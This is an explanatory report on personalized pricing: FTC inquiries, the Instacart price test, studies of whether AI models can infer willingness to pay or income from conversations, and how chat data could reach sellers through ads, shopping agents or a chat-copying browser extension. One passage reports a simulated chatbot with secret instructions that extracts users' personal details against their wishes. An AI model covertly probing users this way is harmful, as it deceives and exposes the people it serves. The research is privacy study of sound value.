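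The six firms had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothes shops, hardware stores and online casinos. But these clients can't all be counted as companies that set individual prices, because some of the tools only help a chain choose a price for each store, some rank search results, and some serve businesses that sell to other businesses. Several of the firms disputed that their products were for individual pricing.

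The tools could use a person's location, device, language settings, past purchases and responses to marketing emails. Some recorded how far a visitor scrolled down a page or whether they highlighted a product's name with the mouse. Clients could add records from data brokers, loyalty programmes, customer support systems and call-tracking services. The staff did not report any use of conversations with AI assistants.

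Much of this data is useful only if someone guesses correctly what it means. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a shop sees a customer choose fast delivery for infant formula and infers a rushed parent who may not care much about price. In another, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway. Because of what the pharmacy knows about them, the regulars pay the normal price while other people pay less.

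Several of the firms said their tools could increase a client's revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several claimed margin increases of 1 to 4 per cent. These are sales claims, and FTC staff did not check them. The figures also don't isolate the effect of personal data, since a tool could raise margins by setting better prices for whole stores or by automating work that employees used to do.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from publishing the findings. He argued that the Commission should have let its staff finish the study instead of rushing to meet a political deadline, and that, even according to the summaries, more work was needed to identify definite effects on prices. After becoming chairman, he closed the inquiry. The staff study shows that the tools existed and had customers, but not how many people paid a different price because of them.

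### The Instacart test

Researchers can also look for individual prices by having many people check the same product at once. In September 2025, three American organisations tried this on the grocery delivery platform Instacart: the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer group Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports the results.

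Five tests, with 437 shoppers in total, covered Target and Safeway stores in four cities. In each test, everyone chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 products to their basket and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers analysed only 193 submissions because many were incomplete or contained mistakes.

About 74 per cent of the products had more than one price. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., for example, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among products whose price varied, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. Whole baskets differed less, by about 7 per cent, partly because about a quarter of the products had only one price. Some shoppers saw higher prices for most kinds of product, but even those with the most expensive baskets sometimes saw the lowest price for an item.

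Groundwork Collaborative calculated that a 7 per cent difference could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is a fair estimate of the difference between a household that always gets expensive baskets and one that always gets cheap ones. But if Instacart assigned prices at random and occasionally changed the assignments, each household's high and low prices would partly cancel out over a year.

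Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and used no personal or demographic data in its tests. The results are consistent with this. Shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone within a group saw the same prices, as they would if the company had randomly given each group its own price list. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. In one test, 14 shoppers in the same conference room still saw different prices, so location cannot explain those differences.

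The comparison does not rule out the use of personal data either. With 193 people spread across five tests, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and they did not collect shopping histories for the Safeway tests. They also could not see what else Instacart knew about each person. A stronger test would use many pairs of accounts that differed in only one respect, such as past purchases, and check whether prices were consistently higher for one kind of account. It would also need pairs of identical accounts to measure how much prices varied for other reasons.

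Randomly assigned prices are not individualized, because they do not depend on anything about the shopper, but a company can use the results of a random test to set individual prices later. At ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra combined the results of a first, random experiment with customers' answers to set the individual prices in a second. They could have used the same results just to choose a better single price, so a shopper who notices a random test cannot tell how the company will use the results.

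Instacart also made an exception to its denial, saying that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. As the coupon example showed, individual discounts can have the same effect as individual prices.

### The dispute over how common it is

On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, gig workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. The FTC has not accused any of them of breaking the law. It is using its power to demand information for market studies, and can ask a federal court to enforce the orders.

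The FTC said that it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study, according to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026). Each company in the new inquiry has 45 days to reply, so the first answers are due around the middle of December 2026.

Five of the nine have publicly denied using personal data in this way, as Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*. Delta, whose denial is the broadest, said it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use any fare product that targets people with individual offers based on personal data. JetBlue said its fares depend on demand and available seats, and that all customers have access to the same fares. Walmart's chief executive said the company does not and will not set prices using income, shopping history or willingness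 to pay.

Target said more narrowly that it does not use personal information to raise prices, which leaves open whether it uses it to decide who gets a discount. Instacart said that it does not use customers' personal information to set prices and that retailers set the prices on its platform. The second claim was not entirely true in 2025. After Target told Groundwork Collaborative that it had no business relationship with Instacart, Instacart acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge.

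When the FTC proposed a disclosure policy in August 2026, it was concerned that individualized prices were becoming more common in markets that had not used them before, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Regarding 'Personalized Pricing'* (2026). Most of the public evidence, however, concerns prices set for groups rather than individuals. For example, the FTC's *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, a staff review of public sources, cites research on online grocers that charge everyone in a delivery postcode the same price.

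### Why companies hold back, or hide it

There is surprisingly little public evidence of companies using individual prices, if such prices can raise profits by 10 per cent. One reason is that customers dislike them. ZipRecruiter's managers insisted on the $499 cap mainly because they feared that higher prices would damage goodwill. Dubé and Misra estimate that the cap cost the company more than half of what it could have gained over the best single price.

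Instacart gave in even faster. The results of the test came out on 9 December 2025, and on 22 December the company ended price tests by retailers on its platform, saying they had "missed the mark for some customers." Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that between those dates, a senator announced a bill to ban individual prices based on personal data, at least twelve members of Congress wrote letters, and Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating. It is therefore hard to say how much of the pressure came from customers and how much from the threat of new laws. Instacart still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts.

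Both cases suggest that concern for their reputation limits what companies will do openly. Ferguson wrote in 2024 that consumers "may well see personalized pricing as unfair or even manipulative" even if it is legal, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted. But customers can only punish a company for something they notice. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment," and hundreds of volunteers had to compare screenshots to show how widely prices varied.

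Fear of a backlash can also lead companies to disguise individual prices instead of giving them up. *Discreet Personalized Pricing* describes how a seller could make them look like dynamic prices. Suppose a camera's web page gets a few visitors a day. When someone arrives whose data suggest they would pay a lot, the shop raises the posted price to suit them and keeps it there for several hours. Anyone else who looks during that time sees the same price, so the price appears to change from time to time for everyone. In the paper's simulations, this works best for products of medium popularity. Pricing algorithms might also end up doing this without anyone intending it. A test like the one on Instacart, in which everyone looks at the same moment, would find no difference between shoppers.

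## How well does a conversation reveal what a person would pay?

An AI model can estimate fairly accurately what another AI model, acting for an imaginary customer, would pay for headphones just by reading that model's conversation with a shop. No published study appears to have shown that a model can do the same for a real person from a real chat history. Models are much less accurate at predicting real people's purchases or incomes, although most have worked from surveys and public posts, which rarely mention the purchase in question.

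### An experiment with AI shoppers

The closest to a direct test is *When Agents Shop for You*, which Soogand Alavi and Salar Nozari of the University of Iowa published in April 2026. They used copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, for every role. One copy played the buyer, and another played a sales assistant selling five pairs of wireless headphones priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The sales assistant could offer up to 10 per cent off and had instructions not to ask about the buyer's budget unless the buyer brought it up. The two exchanged messages for up to four rounds.

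In half of the conversations, the buyer model received a description of a customer but no dollar amount. Alavi and Nozari wrote six descriptions, each meant to suggest a different willingness to pay, from $50 to $500. The $50 customer is a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and the $500 customer is an audiophile who has spent thousands of dollars on a home sound system. In the other half, the buyer model received one of the six amounts as a maximum budget, with strict instructions to keep it secret, and no other information about the customer.

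A third copy of the model then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It could not see the description, the budget or the shop's price list, though the sales assistant nearly always quoted some prices in the conversation. There were 720 conversations in all, 60 for each amount in each condition.

| Target | Average estimate, buyer with a description | Average estimate, buyer with a secret budget |
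|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Average error | $48 | $92 |

The slope is how much the estimate rises when the target rises by a dollar. When the buyer models were given a description, a customer whose target was $100 higher got an estimate about $100 higher. When they were given a secret budget, the estimate was only $21 higher. The models given the exact budget therefore revealed much less about the target than those given no number.

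The slope is more informative here than the average error. At the $200 target, the secret-budget estimates were off by only $31 on average, compared with $63 for the descriptions, because the model guessed about $185 for almost everyone in the middle of the range, which happened to be close. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predictions of personality, where models often had a low average error because they predicted values close to what is typical of people in general.

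### How the shopping gives the buyer away

A buyer model that has only a budget to hide shops like a generic customer, asking about features and warranties in much the same way whether the budget is $50 or $500. A model given a description of the customer tries to shop as that person would. In one transcript, the model acting for the graduate student debates at length whether to spend $90 instead of $50. Models acting for the audiophile ask about technical details such as driver impedance and don't object to a price of $399.99. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence. Instructions to keep a secret can't prevent it, because the model is doing what the customer asked.

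Alavi and Nozari ran several checks to find out where the information was coming from. The original descriptions contained phrases such as "very tight budget", which the buyer model might simply have repeated, so they rewrote them without any financial words, describing only things like the customer's job, home and hobbies. The slope fell to 0.85. Most of the information survived, but the estimate for the graduate student was now $142, higher than the estimate for the customer one step up.

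The model reading the transcripts might also have inferred that the buyer was a student and assumed that students don't pay much. To test this, another copy of the model deleted any mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions or finances from the original transcripts, but left in the questions about products and the reactions to prices. With the edited transcripts, the slope was 0.93 and the average error was $50, both close to the original results. However, some of the edited transcripts still contained strong hints, such as a buyer's opening request for "nothing too fancy" at a reasonable price.

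Deleting every dollar amount from the transcripts had a much larger effect. The model still ranked the six kinds of customer correctly, but its average error rose to $331, and it estimated that the audiophile would pay $1,390. A chat history in which someone discusses a hobby but never a price might therefore help a seller rank its customers without helping it decide what to charge them.

### What an error of $48 is worth

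Estimates with an average error of $48 can still be useful in pricing headphones, as the following example suggests. Suppose a seller has one buyer at each of the six valuations, and the headphones cost nothing to make. The best single price earns $600 in total, or $100 per buyer. Prices of $150, $200 and $300 all earn this much. Then suppose the seller gets an estimate for each buyer that is equally likely to be $48 too high or $48 too low, and applies the same pricing rule to every estimate.

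| Price | Who buys | Profit per buyer | Surplus per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 for all | 4 of 6 | $100.00 | $91.67 |
| The estimate | Half, on average | $84.33 | $24.00 |
| $48 below the estimate, but never below zero | Everyone | $172.50 | $44.17 |
| Each buyer's exact valuation | Everyone | $216.67 | $0 |

The seller should charge $48 less than the estimate. At the full estimate, every buyer whose estimate is too high would refuse to buy. With the discount, the buyer who would pay up to $300 always buys, at either $300 or $204 depending on the direction of the error. Across all six buyers, the seller earns an average of $172.50 each, which is 62 per cent of the way from what the best single price would earn to what perfect knowledge would earn.

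The three buyers with the lowest valuations do better than they would under a single price of $150. The $50 and $100 buyers would not have bought at that price, and the $150 buyer now pays $102 on average. The $200 buyer pays about the same, the $300 buyer pays $102 more on average, and the $500 buyer pays $302 more.

Actual errors are unlikely to be this tidy. In the experiment, the average estimate was above the target for all six kinds of customer, so a seller that charged each buyer the average for their kind would have sold nothing. If the seller cut those averages by 24 per cent, everyone except the $50 buyer would buy, and it would earn about $179 per buyer, ignoring the scatter around the averages. When the buyer model had a secret budget, the estimates varied so little that no percentage change to them would earn more than about $111. To find the right discount, a seller would need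 records of what people had bought at different prices, or an experiment like ZipRecruiter's.

### From imaginary customers to real ones

The headphone experiment shows that one copy of a model can identify the customer description another copy was given to act out, which is much easier than estimating what a person would pay. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a price level and then counted that level as the right answer. Real graduate students differ from one another, and some would spend $300 on headphones. The experiment included no such people, so it could not measure how badly a seller would misjudge them.

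The same model also plays both the buyer and the reader, so they share assumptions about how an audiophile talks. The most expensive headphones in the shop cost $399.99, so no conversation could have shown a buyer accepting a price of $500. The average estimate of $510 must therefore come partly from the model's general assumptions about what audiophiles spend.

Alavi and Nozari tested how much their results depended on their choice of customers by writing two more descriptions for each price level and running another 450 conversations. The overall slope was still 1.00. But an investment analyst, a music enthusiast and an audio engineer, who were all supposed to be willing to pay $300, got average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. Alavi and Nozari expect other models to behave the same way, since role-playing is a general ability of models trained on dialogue. But they tested only one model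 and one product, and no actual customer bought anything.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) is a better guide for real people. It used a survey in which people answered hundreds of questions about themselves and then said whether they would buy each of 40 products at the price shown, such as a 30-pack of fruit juice for $9.43. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, predicted those decisions from the rest of each person's survey. The main test covered 30 people and 20 products.

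The model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When it received only seven relevant answers, about spending habits and taste in brands, along with rules for using them, it was right 62 per cent of the time. In a later round of the survey, the same people repeated their earlier answer in 85 per cent of cases, so a good predictor could have done much better.

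In an appendix, Deng, Ye and Candogan trained two simple statistical rules on other people's purchase decisions, and the rules were right 66 to 69 per cent of the time. When they gave the rules the wrong person's survey answers, one lost about three percentage points of accuracy and the other lost none. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came from knowing the product and its price, which helps a seller choose a single price for everyone. At most about three points came from the person's own answers, and only that part could help a seller charge two people differently.

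Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much the same across 164 questions on topics from politics to luxury goods. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and compared its new answers with the person's own. The model scored 74.8 per cent, on a scale where random answers score 63 per cent. It scored 74.6 per cent when given only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and education, and 73.4 per cent when given nothing about the person. The full history was somewhat more useful for telling people apart. The correlation between the model's answers and people's own was low in both cases, at 0.20 with the full history and 0.15 with the basic facts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

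Models also have built-in valuations that can differ from people's. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms on a user's behalf and used the choices to calculate their willingness to pay for features such as a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than in an earlier study of human guests. Several small models, including a version of Haiku, gave results that made no economic sense, such as a preference for higher prices. A literature review in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a similar problem with off-the-shelf GPT models, whose results sometimes implied that people would pay to avoid a feature they like. Training on real people's choices within the same product category largely fixed this. A company with its own sales data would therefore have a big advantage over one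 with only a general-purpose model and chat transcripts.

None of these studies gave a model someone's actual conversations and checked its estimates against what that person would pay. Researchers could run such a test by adapting the method of *PRISM-X* (2026), in which people talked to four AI assistants and then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The experimenters picked one assistant at random and offered it at the cost of providing it, but only to people who had bid at least that much. Since a bid could not change the price, people had no reason to misstate what the service was worth to them. A study could collect bids like these for ordinary products from people who donate their chat histories. It should then compare the model's estimates from each person's own history with its estimates from the product alone and from a stranger's history.

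### Reading income from text

Researchers have done much more work on guessing facts about people from their writing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 Reddit profiles and had several models guess eight facts about each writer, including age, occupation and income. In one example, GPT-4 correctly deduced that a writer lived in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

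GPT-4's first guess about a writer was right 85.5 per cent of the time overall, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. It was least accurate on income, where it was right in 62.5 per cent of only 40 cases. Even these figures overstate its accuracy, because the researchers did not know the writers' real incomes. They read the posts, recorded what they believed, and left out the cases where they were unsure. The figures therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about people whose posts revealed enough for a confident judgement.

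Even with names, places and numbers removed, GPT-4 could still guess people's location 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with secret instructions to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to tell it. A seller with its own chatbot might therefore be able to get useful information without waiting for customers to volunteer it.

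Later work has not made income much easier to guess. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on artificial posts. They were right 87 to 89 per cent of the time overall, but income was still among the things they guessed least accurately. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) finds that models and human readers both struggle to guess someone's income from the adverts that person sees.

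Khan and colleagues also found that a few posts contain much of the information. On real Reddit histories, their method cited only about 3 per cent of a person's posts as evidence of age or sex. A model given only those posts was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when given the same number of random posts. If chat histories work the same way, a seller could learn a lot from a short extract.

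The best evidence from real chat histories comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model classified 34.5 per cent of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Of those, about 6 per cent (some 25,000 messages) were about wealth or salary, and a quarter were about work or education.

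The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 Indian participants. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or religion, then had a model guess which of four income brackets each person was in. The table shows the scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both wrong guesses and missed cases.

| Source | Monthly income | Education | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
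| ChatGPT conversations | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Google searches | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| YouTube searches | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Conversations were better than searches for guessing education and age, but worse for income. Zaman and Garimella suggest that searches contain more concentrated signs of what people buy, while the clues in conversations are spread over many topics. The test used Llama 3.3, an open model that was then over a year old, and a newer model might do better.

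Income is also only a rough guide to willingness to pay. A poor person who cares about sound quality may pay more for headphones than a rich person who doesn't. In Shiller's Netflix simulations, browsing histories were useful for setting individual prices even though demographics such as income were not. A low score for guessing income from chats therefore does not show that chats would be useless for pricing.

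### What people say that clicks don't show

Conversations can contain facts about a particular purchase that a survey or an income bracket would miss. Someone might mention that their flight leaves tomorrow, that their old headphones have just broken, or that no other shop has the pair they want. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization Matters* that shoppers also tend to reveal what they want over several messages. A conversation can therefore hold more detail than a single search.

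People also mention who is paying. In one version of the hotel experiment, Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company would cover everything. This raised the amounts the models would pay for better rooms, while describing the user as a student on a tight budget lowered them. The experiment measured only the models' choices, but a seller could also infer that a real traveller whose company is paying will spend more and a student on a tight budget less, and would often be right.

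Facts in a chat history that suggest what a person would pay go out of date quickly. Someone who asked about a flight or headphones may since have taken the flight or received the headphones, and a message about being short of money may come from a job the person left two years ago. Reading more of the history does not always help. When Zaman and Garimella had a model guess which country people lived in, it correctly placed 94 per cent of the Brazilians after reading a quarter of their messages, but only 81 per cent after reading all of them.

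A model can also mistake who a conversation is about. People ask assistants to write stories, solve riddles and help with other people's problems. One message in the ChatGPT data reads "I am a Bird. I am a fruit", which the model correctly identified as part of a riddle. But the researchers had told it to assume that questions were about the user unless the user clearly said otherwise, so the 34.5 per cent probably includes some questions asked for somebody else.

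The model that guessed incomes from Google searches made mistakes of this kind. Some high earners looked up schoolwork for their families or other everyday things, and the model placed them in a middle bracket. It placed some students and people on low incomes too high when they looked up expensive products or professional qualifications. A seller that overestimated incomes in this way would quote its highest prices to people who only wished they could buy the product, and would probably lose the sale.

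People could also mislead a seller by lying to the assistant, but they would then get worse advice. The headphone experiment suggests that stating a false budget might not be enough, since a buyer who then asks about driver impedance still sounds like an audiophile. Anyone who starts lying now will also usually have months or years of honest conversations on record.

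## How could a chat history reach the firm that sets the price?

The company that stores a person's conversations with an AI assistant is usually not the company that sets the price of what the person buys next. A conversation can affect that price only if information from it reaches the seller. That could happen if the seller runs the assistant, if the assistant's provider sells advertising based on conversations, if a shopping agent deals with the seller's computers, or if an outsider copies conversations and sells them. All four already happen, but nobody has publicly documented a seller using any of them to charge a person more.

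### Shops with their own assistants

Walmart's app has an assistant called Sparky, Amazon introduced one called Rufus in 2024, and Target, Home Depot and dozens of other retailers have developed their own. Whatever a shopper tells one of these assistants goes straight to the company that sets the prices. Owens (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Your Data, Their Profit* that the retailer can combine this information with past purchases and sometimes with a record of other websites the shopper has visited. Owens runs Groundwork Collaborative, one of the organisations behind the Instacart test.

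Half of the people who use Walmart's app use Sparky, and they spend about 35 per cent more than those who don't, according to an earnings call that Owens cites. People planning a big purchase may be more likely to ask for help, and a shopper can also spend more by buying more things or better ones, so the difference is not evidence that Sparky users pay higher prices. If Walmart charged someone more after they told Sparky their budget, it would break its chief executive's promise not to base prices on willingness to pay.

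Companies have at least considered using conversations to set prices. Hedges (2026), a former chief data officer at Visa who testified at the same hearing, counted 3,143 US patent applications that 23 companies filed between 2015 and 2025 for ways to collect consumer data, set prices and target discounts. In one, filed in 2019, IBM described a system that monitors a person's online communications to find out whether they want a product and how much they know about its price, then adjusts the price they see. The patent now belongs to DoorDash, one of the nine companies in the FTC's current inquiry. Companies patent many things they never build, so this shows only that the idea dates back to at least 2019.

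### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a paid plan. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

An advertiser can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which its ad would be relevant. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages. An auction then chooses between the eligible ads based on their relevance and the advertisers' bids. If the user has ad personalization switched on, OpenAI may also use past chats and memory. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's EU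 privacy policy requires consent for that, but allows the company to choose ads based on the current chat without consent.

A chat history can therefore already affect which ads a person sees, but the advertiser does not receive it. OpenAI promises in *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, that advertisers never get anyone's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. They get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. OpenAI's system writes its own queries and matches ads to them, and advertisers can't see those queries either, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI is also building charts that would show businesses how often ChatGPT mentions them, but not the prompts, according to *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* (Rijo, 2026).

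OpenAI's *Ad policies*, as updated in November 2026, keep ads out of some conversations, including those about a user's grief, health condition, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a death in the family should therefore see no hotel ad next to that conversation, although a passing mention may not be enough to keep ads out. The policies require advertisers to be truthful about prices, but their rules on ad content and business conduct do not forbid charging people different prices.

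Users can also message an advertiser through an ad, and the advertiser sees only those messages. A hotel would learn why a traveller needs a room if the traveller explained it in one of them.

In October 2025, Meta also announced that it would use people's chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps, starting that December in most countries.

### What a click can reveal

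An advertiser can learn something about a conversation without reading it. OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says advertisers can put tracking labels in an ad's link, and the labels stay there when someone clicks. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline* reports that advertisers can also have campaign and ad identifiers added automatically. If a seller writes one ad for people in a hurry and another for people comparing prices, the label shows which ad brought each visitor.

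Suppose a hotel with empty rooms gets 100 visitors from ChatGPT. Twenty need a room tonight and would pay up to $220, and the other 80 would pay up to $120. If the hotel can't tell them apart, its best price is $120, which earns $12,000. Now suppose it runs a separate ad with hints about same-day bookings, which brings in 12 of the 20 urgent travellers and, by mistake, eight of the others.

Among the visitors who click that ad, 60 per cent are urgent, so the hotel earns more by charging everyone who clicks $220. The eight who are not urgent leave, and total profit rises by $240 to $12,240. The 12 urgent travellers pay $1,200 more between them, but the hotel loses the $960 in profit it would have made from the eight who left.

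In this example, the hotel never sees a conversation, and OpenAI keeps every promise in its policy. No public evidence shows a seller doing this, so it is only a possibility. A seller could also easily get it wrong. If the ad had brought in 12 non-urgent travellers instead of eight, charging $220 would have lost the hotel money. OpenAI warns advertisers that context hints are not exact keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in particular conversations, so a real seller might well make more mistakes than the hotel.

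A seller can use what it already knows about its customers to target ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how to upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers and show an ad only to those people. At least 25,000 of them must match ChatGPT users, and OpenAI does not reveal which ones do. But if a customer clicks the ad and then signs in to the seller's website, the seller knows who they are and which ad they clicked, regardless of the list's size.

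Sellers also send data to OpenAI. Advertisers can report purchases along with hashed contact details, which are email addresses or phone numbers converted into codes for matching. OpenAI says this helps measure and improve campaigns. OpenAI could also use the data to learn what people bought after particular kinds of conversation, which a seller could not learn from transcripts alone. OpenAI has not said that it estimates anyone's willingness to pay.

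### Google's Direct Offers

Google has connected conversations to prices more directly. In January 2026 it announced Direct Offers, a pilot in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. The pilot lets retailers show discounts, such as 20 per cent off a rug, to people Google describes as "ready to buy".

In Google's Direct Offers pilot, the retailer chooses which discounts to make available, and Google's Gemini model uses signals from a shopper's conversation and clicks to determine when to show one, according to CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers*. Google has since announced that Gemini will also put together personalized offers, such as product bundles, within limits the retailer sets, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* (2026).

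Two people could therefore pay different amounts for the same rug because of what they typed. This is the closest documented link between a conversation and the price someone pays. However, it works through discounts, and the signals described come from the current shopping session. Google has not said whether it also uses older conversations.

The pilot became part of a wider dispute the same month, just after Google published the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a technical standard that lets AI agents deal directly with retailers' systems. Owens criticised the protocol, citing plans for "cross-sell and upsell modules" in its public roadmap. She warned that Google's shopping tools could make personalized prices harder for people to see and control.

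Google replied that the claims were inaccurate and that it strictly prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It said upselling "is not about overcharging" but is a standard way to show people more expensive products that might interest them, and that the user always chooses what to buy. It described Direct Offers as a pilot for lower prices or extras such as free shipping, and said the pilot "cannot be used to raise prices." Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Prohibit Showing Different Prices In Search/AI Mode vs Website* has the full reply and adds that Google's software can put products in a shop's basket to check the price at checkout. A spokesperson also said UCP is meant only to make the prices in Google's AI tools match retailers' own listings.

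Critics answer that deciding who gets a discount is a way to individualize prices. Swant (2026), in *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws*, notes that Google did not explain in its reply what data it uses to decide who sees an offer, or how shoppers would find out. Owens later told the Senate that consumers cannot rely on a rule set by a platform whose paying customers are retailers.

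Google's rule would not prevent the coupon strategy described earlier. Suppose a rug costs $200 on the shop's website and some people in AI Mode get 20 per cent off. They pay $160, everyone else pays $200, and nobody sees a higher price on Google than on the site. If the shop then raises its own price to $250, people with the discount pay $200 and everyone else pays $250. The shop still complies, although nobody pays less than before the discounts began and most people pay more. The rule also depends on the shop's website showing everybody the same price.

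Google's own marketing supports the critics on one point. Accelerated Digital Media's *Agentic Commerce* reports that Google's advertising liaison, Ginny Marvin, told retailers "You don't need to guess who needs a discount" because Google's AI will decide when to show it. She also said that the pilot aims for sales that would not have happened without the offer. To get those sales cheaply, the system has to withhold the discount from people who would pay full price.

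But whether shoppers lose depends, as with coupons, on whether list prices go up. If a person who is ready to buy is still choosing between two shops, the offer looks more like the competition for individual customers that lowered prices in Thisse and Vives's model. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer who says she is the last person to give Google the benefit of the doubt, told Swant that Google's upselling tool resembles ordinary search advertising and is not surveillance pricing. A retailer's list prices before and after it joins the pilot would be better evidence than either side's account of what the tools are for.

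### When an agent deals with the shop

UCP also makes it easier for a shopping agent to buy things without a person visiting the shop's website. According to PPC Land, an agent can use it to find products, agree the terms of a purchase, link the customer's identity and handle what happens after the sale. The prices the agent receives can depend on stock, current discounts and the customer's loyalty programme status.

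An agent can reveal information about its user without sending the shop a transcript. It has to specify what it is shopping for, and Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment suggests that the way an agent shops can reveal a good deal about its user's budget. Linking the customer's identity may reveal more, because the shop can then look up everything it has already collected or bought about them.

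Owens gave the Senate the example of a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then tells it to order a thermometer and medicine. She argued that the assistant could charge the parent more because it can infer that the purchase is urgent. But under UCP the retailer sets the price, and it wouldn't know about the fever unless the assistant revealed it, perhaps indirectly by requesting the fastest delivery. Even then, to charge the parent more, the retailer would have to raise the price on its own site too or break Google's rule. The harm Owens describes could occur if Google shared the conversation or set the price itself, but Google isn't known to do either.

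An agent could also protect its user by asking for the price before revealing who the user is, and linking the loyalty account only if the member price is lower. Whether agents will do this depends on how their providers design them and whether shops will quote prices to customers they can't identify.

### Chats that outsiders copy

The clearest evidence that third parties can obtain chat histories comes from Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that it was copying people's conversations with AI assistants. The extension offered a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address from the websites they visit. It had more than six million users on Chrome and a "Featured" badge, which Google gives to extensions that its staff have reviewed.

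According to Koi, the copying began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another targeted assistant, the extension inserted a script that replaced the two browser functions web pages use to send and receive data. Every message then passed through the extension's code before it appeared on the screen. The extension sent the prompts, replies, timestamps and conversation identifiers to Urban VPN's servers. It did this even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

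Koi found the same code in seven other extensions from the same publisher, including an ad blocker, with more than eight million users in total. Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had installed the VPN before July 2025 also got the new code.

The company behind Urban VPN is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. The company's privacy policy disclosed that it collected AI prompts and replies and shared browsing data with BiScience to make commercial products. It also stated, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." But the extension's page in Chrome's store said it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses, and a notice shown to new users described the processing of "ChatAI communication" only as part of protecting them. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls this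 a grey area, where a company technically discloses something most people would never knowingly accept.

Koi's analysis of the code shows that the extension copied conversations and sent them away. The evidence that other companies received them comes from the privacy policy. Koi did not name a company that bought them, and nobody has shown that a seller or employer used them to set a price or wage.

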